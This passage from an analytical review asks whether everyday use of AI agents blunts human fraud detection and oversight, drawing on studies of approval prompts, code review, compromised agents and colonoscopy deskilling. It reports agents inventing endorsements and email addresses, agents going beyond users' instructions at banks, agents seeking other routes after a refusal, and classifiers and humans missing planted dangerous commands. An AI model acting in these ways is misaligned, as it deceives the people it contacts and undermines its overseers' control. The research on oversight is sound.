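The closest measurement of a sign becoming less informative comes from hiring. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs. Employers there used to favour applicants whose cover letters closely matched the job description, which suggested effort and interest. In April 2023 the site gave paying members a tool that wrote such a letter with one click, and employers could not see who had used it.

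The researchers analysed 5.8 million bids over eight months. After the launch, the correlation between how well a letter matched the job and whether the employer contacted the applicant fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, so applicants who wrote their own got less credit for them. The drop appeared within a month and was larger among employers who had recently hired for similar work. Employers gave more weight to applicants' records on the site, which are harder to fake but put newcomers at a disadvantage.

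OpenAI released GPT-4 a month before the tool came out, which may have caused part of the drop. The case also differs from the clerk's, because on Freelancer.com a sign of quality spread to weaker applicants, while agents would spread a warning sign to honest requests. In both cases, the sign becomes less reliable for telling the two groups apart.

Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion, so the employers seem to have adapted without much harm. A clerk may find it harder to adapt because clerks get much less feedback than employers, who soon see the work of the people they hire.

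### Legitimate agents that look suspicious

Legitimate agents already look suspicious to security software. *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports data for July to September 2026 from Arkose Labs, which sells protection against online fraud. In 97.7% of the sessions that Arkose judged legitimate, the agent gave no verified identity. Meta's Muse looked like an ordinary Chrome browser. Another agent, Instinct, used techniques common among criminals, so 96.8% of its sessions appeared to carry medium or high risk. Arkose linked no session from either agent to an attack.

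If 96.8% of harmless sessions look risky, knowing that a session looks risky raises the odds that it is an attack by at most about 3%, even if every attack looks risky. Arkose has a commercial interest in the problem, and it may have missed some attacks. Its figures also describe how software classified the sessions, and a person reading a request would see different signs.

Other advice on spotting bad agents may have the same problem. ASIS International's *Defending Against Online Fraud in the Age of Agentic AI* recommends looking for virtual machines, proxy networks, unusual timing and identical actions at the same moment. A legitimate agent running in a data centre could show several of these signs. Visa has warned that shops' bot detection can mistakenly block purchases by legitimate agents.

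Banks face a similar problem with customers' accounts. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in October that unvetted agents were getting into accounts at US banks. According to EconoTimes' *Axios Reports AI Agents Reached U.S. Bank Accounts, Sometimes Beyond Instructions* (2026), customers had generally given the agents their login details, but some agents appeared to go beyond their instructions. A login by someone other than the account holder used to be a strong sign of theft, but it now has a common innocent explanation. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* reports that banks struggle to tell agents from people and that some are blocking agents. It also mentions an agent that phoned a bank, so bank staff as well as software may have to judge such requests.

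Harmless agents can also make false claims, as con artists do. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky describes the AI Village, where several agents pursue open-ended goals online. Over two weeks, its Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, most of which contained errors or inventions. Heifer International had turned down a tool that the agents built, but the agents told other charities that Heifer had validated it. They also invented most of the email addresses, so only a few dozen messages reached anyone. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may be more accurate. But someone who received such an email and checked the endorsement would have found a false claim that was not part of a fraud. After a few such cases, a false endorsement would be weaker evidence of fraud.

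Some scams copy a routine procedure and add a step that gives a criminal access. For example, a web page may imitate a CAPTCHA or a program's installation instructions. People who set up an agent often have to connect accounts, grant permissions and install add-ons for good reasons. As more legitimate software requires these steps, an unfamiliar request for access should become weaker evidence of a scam. This is a prediction, and no one seems to have measured whether people who use agents fall for such scams more often.

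### Who is asking, and what they want

Knowing who sent a request does not settle whether to grant it. In *When Anthropomorphic Realism Backfires*, a paper for an information-systems conference, Kim, D'Arcy and Straub (2026) distinguish "surface ambiguity", which is doubt about whether a requester is a person, a legitimate agent or an impostor, from "interpretive ambiguity", which is doubt about the request's purpose and legitimacy. They argue that settling one doubt can make people worse at settling the other, because an agent that seems smooth and natural puts people at ease about who is asking, and they then look less closely at what it is asking for.

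Kim and colleagues plan to test this with requests from IT support. They will vary how quickly the agent replies, to change how human it seems, and whether it appeals to authority and urgency. They predict that people will give away the most passwords when they feel sure who is asking but the request itself is doubtful. The paper does not report results.

An earlier experiment loosely fits the prediction. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, people exchanged messages with a human and an AI partner for a week. They trusted the AI more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human's. But the AI was posing as a person, so the result does not show how people treat an agent that identifies itself as an AI.

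Some frauds would get past a perfect identity check. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026), which tests fraud detection for agents that spend money, includes 20 types of fraud. In six of them, the seller is who it claims to be, but it may overcharge for a real service. People cannot review such payments one by one, because the median payment was $0.007 and a human review cost 143 times as much. Someone could still review each seller's weekly total, where steady overcharging might show up.

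### Requests from agents in software projects

The best records of how people handle agents' requests come from software projects. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which other developers can review before it is added. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) compared about 9,600 pull requests from agents with 5,600 from people in the same projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Of the pull requests that received any review, 8% of the agents' and 25% of the people's had only human reviewers. The rest had an AI reviewer, with or without a person.

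People were less absent than that gap suggests. In the study, at least one person reviewed about 30% of all the agents' requests and 31% of those from humans. But about a quarter of people's comments on agents' requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix an error, compared with under 2% on human requests. This doesn't show that people checked less well, since someone can read a request carefully before telling an agent to fix something.

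Developers report being more suspicious of agents. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61% said they want more evidence before approving an AI's pull request than a person's. If they still had doubts, 44% would block an AI's request, compared with 19% for a person's. For AI requests, they said they relied less on the author's track record and more on working through critical cases themselves. People should respond this way when an old sign stops being useful, and the finding counts against the worry that exposure to agents makes everyone more trusting.

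People's survey answers may differ from what they do. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and others in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code change. Labelling the change as written by AI had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was complex. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code. The additional rounds could reflect extra care or code that needed more corrections.

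Reviewers may also be learning new ways to spot abnormal requests. Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) found in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* that five coding agents describe their pull requests in distinct styles, and that reviewers' response times and approval rates vary by agent. A reviewer who knows an agent's style might notice a forgery that doesn't match it, although a criminal could use the same agent to write the forgery.

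None of these studies planted fraudulent requests among genuine ones from other people's agents, so they don't show whether people became worse at catching fraud. They also didn't follow the same people before and after agents became common. *The Mirage of Safety* (Abouzahra, 2026) calls the suspected loss of vigilance the "AI Guard-Down Effect", but it offers a theory and a plan for experiments rather than results. The claim that agents make strange requests look normal therefore rests on arithmetic, the cover letters and signs that legitimate agents do look odd.

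### Trust as the starting point

So far the clerk has weighed each sign statistically. Truth-default theory, developed by the communication researcher Timothy Levine, holds that people usually presume others are honest until something prompts doubt, such as an obvious motive to lie, a story that conflicts with known facts or a warning from someone else. This saves effort and is usually right, because most messages are honest. If agents make odd requests common, an odd request may no longer prompt doubt, and the clerk would then not weigh the evidence at all.

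A related model by Hee Sun Park and Levine shows how accuracy depends on the share of honest messages:

accuracy = (share honest × share of honest messages judged correctly) + (share dishonest × share of lies judged correctly)

Suppose someone correctly judges 80% of honest messages and 40% of lies. Their accuracy is 60% if half the messages are honest and almost 80% if 99% are, but they miss 60% of lies in both cases. If a company brings in agents, its staff's accuracy could therefore rise simply because more of the requests are honest.

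Levine, Clare and colleagues tested the model in three experiments with a total of 568 people (*The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*). Accuracy rose in a straight line with the share of honest messages, both for people who took part in the conversation and for those who only watched. We should expect a straight line if people catch the same share of lies however rare lies are. But in the search experiments described earlier, people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. The model may therefore overestimate the share of fraud people catch, because fraud is far rarer than lies in a typical experiment.

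Truth-default theory also gives a reason to worry less, because it holds that people's manner is mostly a poor guide to whether they are lying. If stiff wording appeared in 25% of frauds and 20% of genuine requests before agents arrived, it was already a weak sign of fraud, and little is lost if agents make it weaker. The loss matters most for signs that used to be rare in genuine requests and strongly suggested fraud, such as a stranger logging in to a customer's account.

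### Dropping a rule because nothing has gone wrong

A growing tolerance of odd requests is different from normalisation of deviance, though people often call it that. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a book about the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. On earlier flights, engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. The design did not allow for such damage, but the shuttles kept returning safely, and the engineers came to treat it as acceptable. The group had departed from its own standard, and the danger remained.

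The security researcher Johann Rehberger applies the idea to AI in an essay that Willison (2025) summarises. He argues that when organisations relax their safety rules and get away with it, the relaxed attitude starts to become part of their culture. A company might, for instance, forbid agents that read outside email from making payments, then waive the rule for one busy week and never restore it. Willison raises the related concern of prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that an agent reads, and doubts that anyone will care about it until there is a prominent case of serious financial harm.

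If many genuine requests now arrive at night, a clerk who stops treating night-time requests as suspicious is responding to a real change. A company may also stop phoning suppliers about new bank details because its last 200 calls found no fraud. Those calls are weak evidence, though, because 200 genuine changes in a row are likely even if 1 change in 1,000 is fraudulent.

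## What has been measured in people who supervise AI agents?

In August 2026 Anthropic published a test in which one dangerous command was planted among the actions each person was approving for a coding agent. Other researchers have studied how people review agents' code, whether they notice that an attacker has compromised their agent, and how they change their permission settings. None of these studies followed the same people through months of ordinary work with bad requests planted in it, so they show more about how well people supervise agents than about whether doing it over time makes them worse at it.

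### One dangerous command per tester

A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew the project only as a coding study. The testers used Anthropic's Claude Code in a purpose-built environment and answered its approval prompts. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded the tester's answer. The testers knew that they were being evaluated, but not that their answers to the prompts were the focus.

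Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. Anthropic ran the same commands through the classifier in its "auto mode", an automated check that can replace approval prompts, and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). Testers had approved 800 of those 937. They stopped six commands that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
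| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Letting either the tester or the classifier block a command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Willison agreed that auto mode is better than constant prompts but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the commands. People would have been a poor backup for those, since they stopped only 5% of the commands the classifier allowed, compared with about 15% of the ones it stopped. The commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people to spot as well.

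The experiment also counted one refusal as a success, which may overstate how well users did. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents usually look for another way to finish the task after a user refuses permission. A user may therefore have to stop the same bad idea more than once.

### How much of the failure came from repetition?

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. This is the most direct evidence so far that people supervise an agent less well as the number of prompts grows.

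Even testers who had seen few prompts approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, compared with 95% after 50 prompts. If all 1,053 testers had done as well as those early in a session, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143. About 874 of the 910 misses would still have happened, so repetition within the session explains only about 4% of them.

Something else must therefore explain most of the misses. Some testers may not have understood what the command would do, or may not have cared what happened to a computer that wasn't theirs. Others may already have had a habit of approving prompts. A professional who had used coding agents for a year could have approved thousands before the study began, so the 83% may include some effect of earlier repetition. Testing people who had never used a coding agent would help show how large that effect is.

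The fall from 17% to 5% is also less certain than it looks. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. People who approve prompts without reading them get through more in an hour, so those who reached 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. Randomizing when the command appeared would not fully solve this, because only testers who got through 50 prompts could see it after that point. Anthropic also did not report how many testers were in each group. If 100 testers saw the command after 50 prompts and five stopped it, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%.

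Anthropic also didn't report how often testers refused harmless commands. Without this false-alarm rate, we can't tell whether they became worse at recognising danger or simply more reluctant to refuse anything. Suppose early testers refused 3% of harmless commands, which would give them a d′ of about 0.9. If late testers also refused 3%, their d′ would be about 0.2, meaning they could barely tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. But if late testers refused only 0.5%, their d′ would still be about 0.9, and greater reluctance to refuse would explain the whole fall.

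It is hard to say whether people would do better or worse in their own work. They have more to lose when the agent is working on their own files, but the testers knew someone was evaluating them and may have tried harder than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and published the experiment to explain why it was making auto mode the default.

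Anthropic also studied real use by having a model grade any harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Unlike the experiment, this comparison covered users' own projects, but nobody assigned users to a mode. The manual sessions may have involved riskier work, because Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes by hand.

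### Approving commands but rejecting plans

Anthropic put the share of commands that Claude Code users approve when prompted at 93% in March 2026 and 97% in August. The rise does not necessarily mean that users became less careful. Some had switched to auto mode between those dates, so the people still answering prompts may have differed from the earlier group.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't simply agree to whatever an agent proposes. A plan describes what the agent is about to do with the user's project, and most users have an opinion about that, whereas a single command may mean little to someone who doesn't know why the agent needs it.

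Habituation would also produce this difference, because plans are much less frequent than commands and look different, but the comparison can't show that it was the cause. Users may reject a plan because they have changed their minds or prefer another approach, not because they think it is dangerous. A larger share of plans than of commands may also deserve rejection. To find out whether people check plans more carefully, researchers would have to plant the same dangerous step in both.

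### A test that counted false alarms

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) counted both kinds of error among 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in an imaginary day of emails, appointments and a trip to the airport. The user's requests called for 11 of the actions. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond those requests.

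In one group, 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They stopped 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of those the task required. That gives a false-alarm rate of 5.9% and a d′ of about 1.8, so they could tell the two kinds of action apart reasonably well. They did worst on an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 30 of the 34 approved. Many travellers would be happy for an assistant to do this. Excluding that call, the group stopped about 68% of the unrequested actions.

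These people did far better than Anthropic's testers, but their job was easier. The prompts described each action in plain language. Seven of the 18 actions were bad, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. Yan's participants had also just answered questions about what they would let an assistant do with their money, messages, files and private data, which probably made them more alert. The group that approved every action spent about eight seconds on each prompt, or under two and a half minutes on all 18, so the study provides little evidence about fatigue.

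Yan also tried giving people fewer prompts. For 44 participants, a model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten, seven of which were bad, to the participant. These participants stopped 53.9% of the bad actions, no more than the people who answered all 18 prompts. Another 35 participants first chose, for each of four kinds of action, whether the assistant could go ahead, had to ask, or must never do it. They mostly chose "ask", received about 11 prompts on average, and approved two-thirds of the bad actions they were asked about.

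This is evidence against the idea that people will check properly once they have fewer prompts to answer. It is only weak evidence against approval fatigue, because answering 18 prompts is hardly tiring. The two-thirds figure needs some care because people who had chosen "never" for a kind of action got no prompts about it, so the prompts went mainly to people with more permissive views. But the group with rules stopped fewer bad actions overall than the group that approved everything by hand, even when Yan counted the ones a rule had blocked.

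### Seven months of code review

Yu and colleagues followed 400 people over time. Each had reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents on GitHub in 2025, and together they submitted 11,429 reviews. The pull requests contained no planted errors. A reviewer on GitHub can approve a change, ask for corrections or just leave comments.

Yu's team sorted the reviews by how many the reviewer had already done and divided them into ten equal groups. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the time in the first group and 42.4% in the last. Requests for corrections fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on particular lines of code fell from an average of 1.01 per review to 0.79. Among individual reviewers, 52% approved more often in the second half of their reviews than in the first, while 28% approved less often.

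Even the experienced reviewers had an approval rate of 42%, far below the 97% for commands in Claude Code. The two figures are not directly comparable, though, because a reviewer may comment on a pull request several times before approving it.

The reviewers may have approved more of the agents' code because they became used to it and stopped reading it closely. The code may also have improved, which would justify approving more of it. Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation and give several reasons, but none of them rules out better code. They did not measure the quality of the code, and they say that this prevents a firm conclusion.

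Approval of the agents' code rose much more with a reviewer's experience than with the date. If the agents were simply improving, approval should have risen with the date. But a person who works with an agent for months may also learn which tasks it does well and how to describe them. If the reviewers were assigning the tasks, the code they received could have improved as they gained experience.

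Yu and colleagues also looked at code written by people in the same projects. Reviewers approved it 37.8% of the time in January 2025 but only 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' code was rising. It is therefore unlikely that reviewers were becoming more lenient about everything, and there is no sign that any leniency towards agents' code spread to people's code. But the same pattern would appear whether reviewers had grown careless with agents' code or were correctly responding to improvements in it.

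Yu's team found that reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. The drop in comments doesn't by itself show careless reading, because reviewers have less need to comment on a change they approve than on one they want corrected. Comments should therefore fall when approvals rise, even if everyone reads as carefully as before.

The higher approval rate could explain nearly all of the fall if approvals came with no comments. The other reviews in the first group would then have averaged 1.01 ÷ 0.721, or about 1.4 comments. With the last group's approval rate, the overall average would drop to 1.4 × 0.576, or about 0.81, almost exactly what Yu and colleagues found. If approvals came with half as many comments as other reviews, the average would drop only to about 0.92, and most of the fall would need another explanation. The researchers could settle this by comparing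 later approvals with earlier ones, and later requests for corrections with earlier ones.

The median wait between the opening of a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours. This is weak evidence of how long reviewers spent examining each request, because the wait includes time in the queue. A reviewer could leave a request for a day and then approve it in ten seconds.

### Agents that had turned against their users

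In the studies so far, people judged a command, an action or a piece of code. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice that something is wrong with the agent's work as a whole. They recruited 303 people online and had each use an agent the researchers had compromised to complete three tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, arranging travel or answering email. One agent overstated the price charged by a taxi company's rival. Another mentioned a user's heart surgery in the notes on a flight booking.

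After each task, Li and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable", and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. They also compared three kinds of warning, showing each participant only one.

| Warning | Share who noticed anything | Technical professionals | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A notice at the start | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| A reminder beside every answer | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
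| An alert that interrupted the task | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

The notice at the start did little, partly because only 24% of the people who got it remembered seeing it. Even among those who got the interrupting alert, 75% noticed no problem, although the alert appeared when the agent's output was suspicious and they had to acknowledge it before continuing. Far fewer people could say what was wrong than noticed a problem, and with the notice alone, 2.7% described it correctly.

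Something was wrong in every task, so rarity cannot explain these misses as it might explain a clerk's. However, participants had no reason to expect anything wrong, and the researchers had encouraged them to concentrate on the work. One participant said they had been too focused on solving problems to notice any alerts.

The alerts helped most when people could check the result easily. For cover letters, the share who noticed something rose from 6.3% with the notice to 40% with the alert, and for web searches it rose from 9.8% to 50%. The gains were much smaller for travel (7.9% to 15%) and email (9.3% to 15%), where people had to compare more information. Each figure probably comes from a few dozen people at most, so the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain. A clerk would face a similar problem if they got an alert about new bank details and could compare them only with the supplier's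 forged email.

Some warnings also had the unwelcome side effect of raising trust in AI among people who noticed nothing wrong. Those who had seen reminders or alerts often reported a larger increase in trust than those who had seen only the notice. One said the alert had improved their "overall sense of safety". They seem to have taken the warning as a sign that the system was protecting them, although it was meant to make them check more carefully.

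Li and colleagues call the results for technical professionals the "Expert's Paradox" and suggest that experts judge the quality of an agent's work but assume the agent is honest. The evidence for a paradox is weak. Under every warning, professionals noticed less than other participants by only three or four percentage points, which could easily be chance in groups of this size. People with relevant backgrounds also got the medical and coding tasks, so they faced a different mix of problems from everyone else. The safer conclusion is that technical expertise gave no visible protection.

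The numbers in this study are also rough. Li and colleagues report assigning 101, 103 and 99 people to the three warnings, but their results list groups of 183, 60 and 60. Their comparisons of different kinds of people imply that participants noticed something in 75 of 909 tasks, or 8.3%, which cannot be the average of groups that scored 8.6%, 20% and 25%. The gap between the notice and the alert is large enough to hold with either set of group sizes, but the gap between the reminder and the alert is not.

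There was also no group with honest agents, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 8.6% to 25% came from better detection and how much from greater readiness to say something seemed odd. Some people might answer "unsure" even when nothing had gone wrong, and an alert could make that answer more common. Li and colleagues report that alerts also raised the share who correctly described the problem, to 17.2%, which suggests that at least some of the rise came from better detection.

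### Do frequent users notice less?

Li's study is one of the few that compare frequent and less frequent AI users. Less frequent users noticed something in 10.3% of tasks and frequent users in 8.0%. The difference is in the direction expected if frequent use makes people less observant, but it is not statistically significant (p = 0.209).

An effect would have been hard to detect in this study. Only 39 of the 303 participants used AI occasionally or less, and the percentages are consistent with this group noticing a problem in 12 of its 117 tasks and the more frequent users in 63 of their 792. With so few cases, the results are compatible with frequent users noticing problems anywhere from about eight percentage points less often than others to three or four points more often. Participants also reported how often they used any AI, including chatbots, rather than how many requests they had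 approved. Someone who chats with an AI every day may never have answered an approval prompt.

Bad experiences with AI seem to matter more. People who had met problems with AI before, or weren't sure whether they had, noticed something in 9.5% of tasks, compared with 5.0% for people who had not. This fits the idea that a long run without trouble makes people less watchful. But the experience may not be the cause, because naturally watchful people will also have spotted more of AI's mistakes in the past.

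The researchers had compromised every agent in the experiment, yet one teacher wrote, "I used to think that AI needed to be double/triple checked," and added that this time it had been fine. This may be how the change happens, since people can become more trusting when they never find out about an agent's mistakes.

Li and colleagues studied each participant for only about 40 minutes and acknowledge that they would need to follow people for weeks or months to see how vigilance changes. Comparing frequent and occasional users at a single point in time cannot replace such a long-term study.

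### Following an agent without noticing

People may also go along with an agent because it has persuaded them. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code and recommended whether to keep or drop a policy. They had to make several choices along the way. For each, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it.

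In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, the analysts chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

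Both options were reasonable, so the analysts did nothing wrong by following the agent. The trial therefore doesn't measure how well people catch mistakes, and it can't show whether experience with agents makes them more compliant. It does suggest that asking people whether they checked an agent's work is a poor way to find out, because an analyst who had adopted the agent's reasoning could sincerely report having thought the matter through. The analyst's account might have looked much the same if an attacker, rather than a coin flip, had set the agent's preference.

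### When the agent stops asking

All of these studies gave people something to review. In practice, many users have set their agents to ask less often or not at all. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run some commands without asking. Anthropic puts rules that allow any command at 5%, and rules that allow any program in a language such as Python, which are almost as broad, at another 43%. The use of such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

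A user who has written a broad approval rule will miss every dangerous command it covers, however alert they are, because those commands never produce a prompt. If half of the dangerous commands in an office produced no prompt, and people stopped 13.6% of the rest, they would stop 6.8% overall. Experiments in which everyone sees a prompt can therefore make human oversight look better than it is.

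*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files. Weaknesses in the user's review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user had seen a prompt, but it did not give enough information to judge the action. For example, a prompt to run an ordinary-looking setup program does not show what the code inside it does. People are more likely to report an agent's failures than its successes, so these figures do not show how risky automatic approval is. They do suggest that missing prompts deserve at least as much attention as badly read ones.

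People who switch off approval prompts may still be paying attention. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a study Anthropic published in February 2026 of how people use its agents. New users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users.

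Anthropic suggests that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users check each step before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when they see something going wrong. If this is right, a fall in refused prompts would exaggerate the loss of oversight, because some of the checking now happens while the agent works. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study's text, adds that Claude Code requires manual approval by default, so part of the change may come from users who prefer a more independent agent and adjust the settings as they learn what it can do.

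More interruptions do not necessarily mean that people catch more bad actions. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they already had what they needed. Experienced users may also give agents longer tasks, which give them more time to interrupt in each turn. And people who found agents hard to supervise may have given up long before their 750th session, leaving a more capable group.

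Interrupting an agent is also a harder way to prevent damage. Once approval is automatic, actions go ahead even when the user looks away, and a user who notices the agent deleting the wrong folder may be too late to save it. Researchers could measure how much protection interruptions provide by planting a simulated harmful action in sessions without approval prompts and recording how many users stop it before it finishes.

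## Does relying on AI weaken detection when the AI is absent?

A clerk who has stopped reading an agent's approval prompts may still be able to spot a fraud. If the clerk ignores only these prompts, the company can deal with the problem by changing them. But if the clerk has lost some skill at spotting fraud, or no longer bothers to look for it, criminals can manipulate the clerk more easily in any setting.

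To tell the two apart, researchers have to test people after taking the AI away. The best-known field study of this kind comes from medicine.

### Polish doctors on days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Newer software marks suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. As part of a trial, the centres then used it on some days and not on others.

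The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the AI software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. This is a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

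Nobody knows how many adenomas the doctors missed, so the detection rate could have fallen because they got worse at spotting adenomas or because fewer of the later patients had any. Approval rates for agents' requests have the same weakness.

The mix of patients may well have changed. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that a heavier workload could have lowered detection by itself. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might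 only have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues add that detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which may be partly regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, compared with 28.4% of those they did alone before the software arrived. The difference isn't statistically significant, but randomised trials had found that such software raises detection by about eight points. If the doctors had only become worse at working alone, their results with the software should have been better than before. Detection would fall both with and without the software if doctors were overworked, saw patients with fewer adenomas, or had come to look less carefully in all their examinations. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials may have exaggerated the software's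 benefit because the doctors in them were also worse than usual when working without it.

In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors may reallocate their skills, practising that part less and paying more attention to others, such as checking that the camera sees the whole bowel lining. This would be harmful mainly when the tool is missing or wrong. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

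### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. This trial measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

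Among the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before the software was introduced and 27.2% after its removal. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, probably because those who already found more polyps did a larger proportion of the final examinations, rather than because the doctors had learned. If each doctor had kept their original rate, the group's average would still have risen to 35.8%.

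The trial does not rule out a modest loss. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%. These doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The trial also did not count polyps smaller than 5 mm. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so any loss there probably involved less serious growths, some of which the Norwegian trial would not have counted.

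Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the doctors in their own study had stopped. They suggest that the loss may be temporary and fade once the software has gone. A Japanese study makes this explanation less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at a centre where half of the examination rooms had the software, so they switched between working with and without it, as in Poland. Detection without the software did not decline over three years and 4,712 matched patients. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas beforehand improved. However, gains from three years of ordinary practice could have hidden a small loss.

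Mitchell and colleagues write that studies of sustained AI use document deskilling and reduced vigilance, but the evidence from colonoscopy no longer supports so firm a statement. One study with serious confounding found a decline in detection, and two later studies, which had weaknesses of their own, did not. Colonoscopy is also an imperfect guide to fraud detection, because adenomas are found in about a quarter of patients, whereas forged requests are rare and made by people trying to get them past the clerk.

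### Spotting fake news after help from a chatbot

An experiment on fake news is more relevant to fraud because it tested whether people could recognise deception. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) measured how well 67 people judged news headlines and pictures, half of them fabricated, in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, people judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again, then judged new items alone. The researchers had removed the items that the chatbot got wrong in testing, so people had little reason to doubt it.

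People judged news items about 21 percentage points more accurately with the chatbot. But when they judged new items alone afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Nearly all of the decline came from mistaking fake news for real. They recognised real news about as well as before, so they seem to have become less able to tell the two apart, not just more inclined to call items real.

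This does not show a lasting loss, because people made those judgments right after using the chatbot. The judgments at the start of each session are a better test, since people had then gone two weeks without it. Accuracy on those was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so there may have been no change or a considerable loss. Rani and colleagues infer that people partly recovered between sessions and that the sharper fall right after chatbot use reflects short-term dependence or tiredness.

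The experiment also had no group that judged news without ever using the chatbot. People who do the same task three times for a fixed payment may get careless by the third session with or without AI.

People were poor judges of whether they had improved. Eighteen of the 67 participants were sceptical at first but later said the AI had taught them to spot fakes, although the group as a whole had not improved. Surveys that ask people whether AI has sharpened or dulled their judgment may therefore be a poor measure of how well they detect deception.

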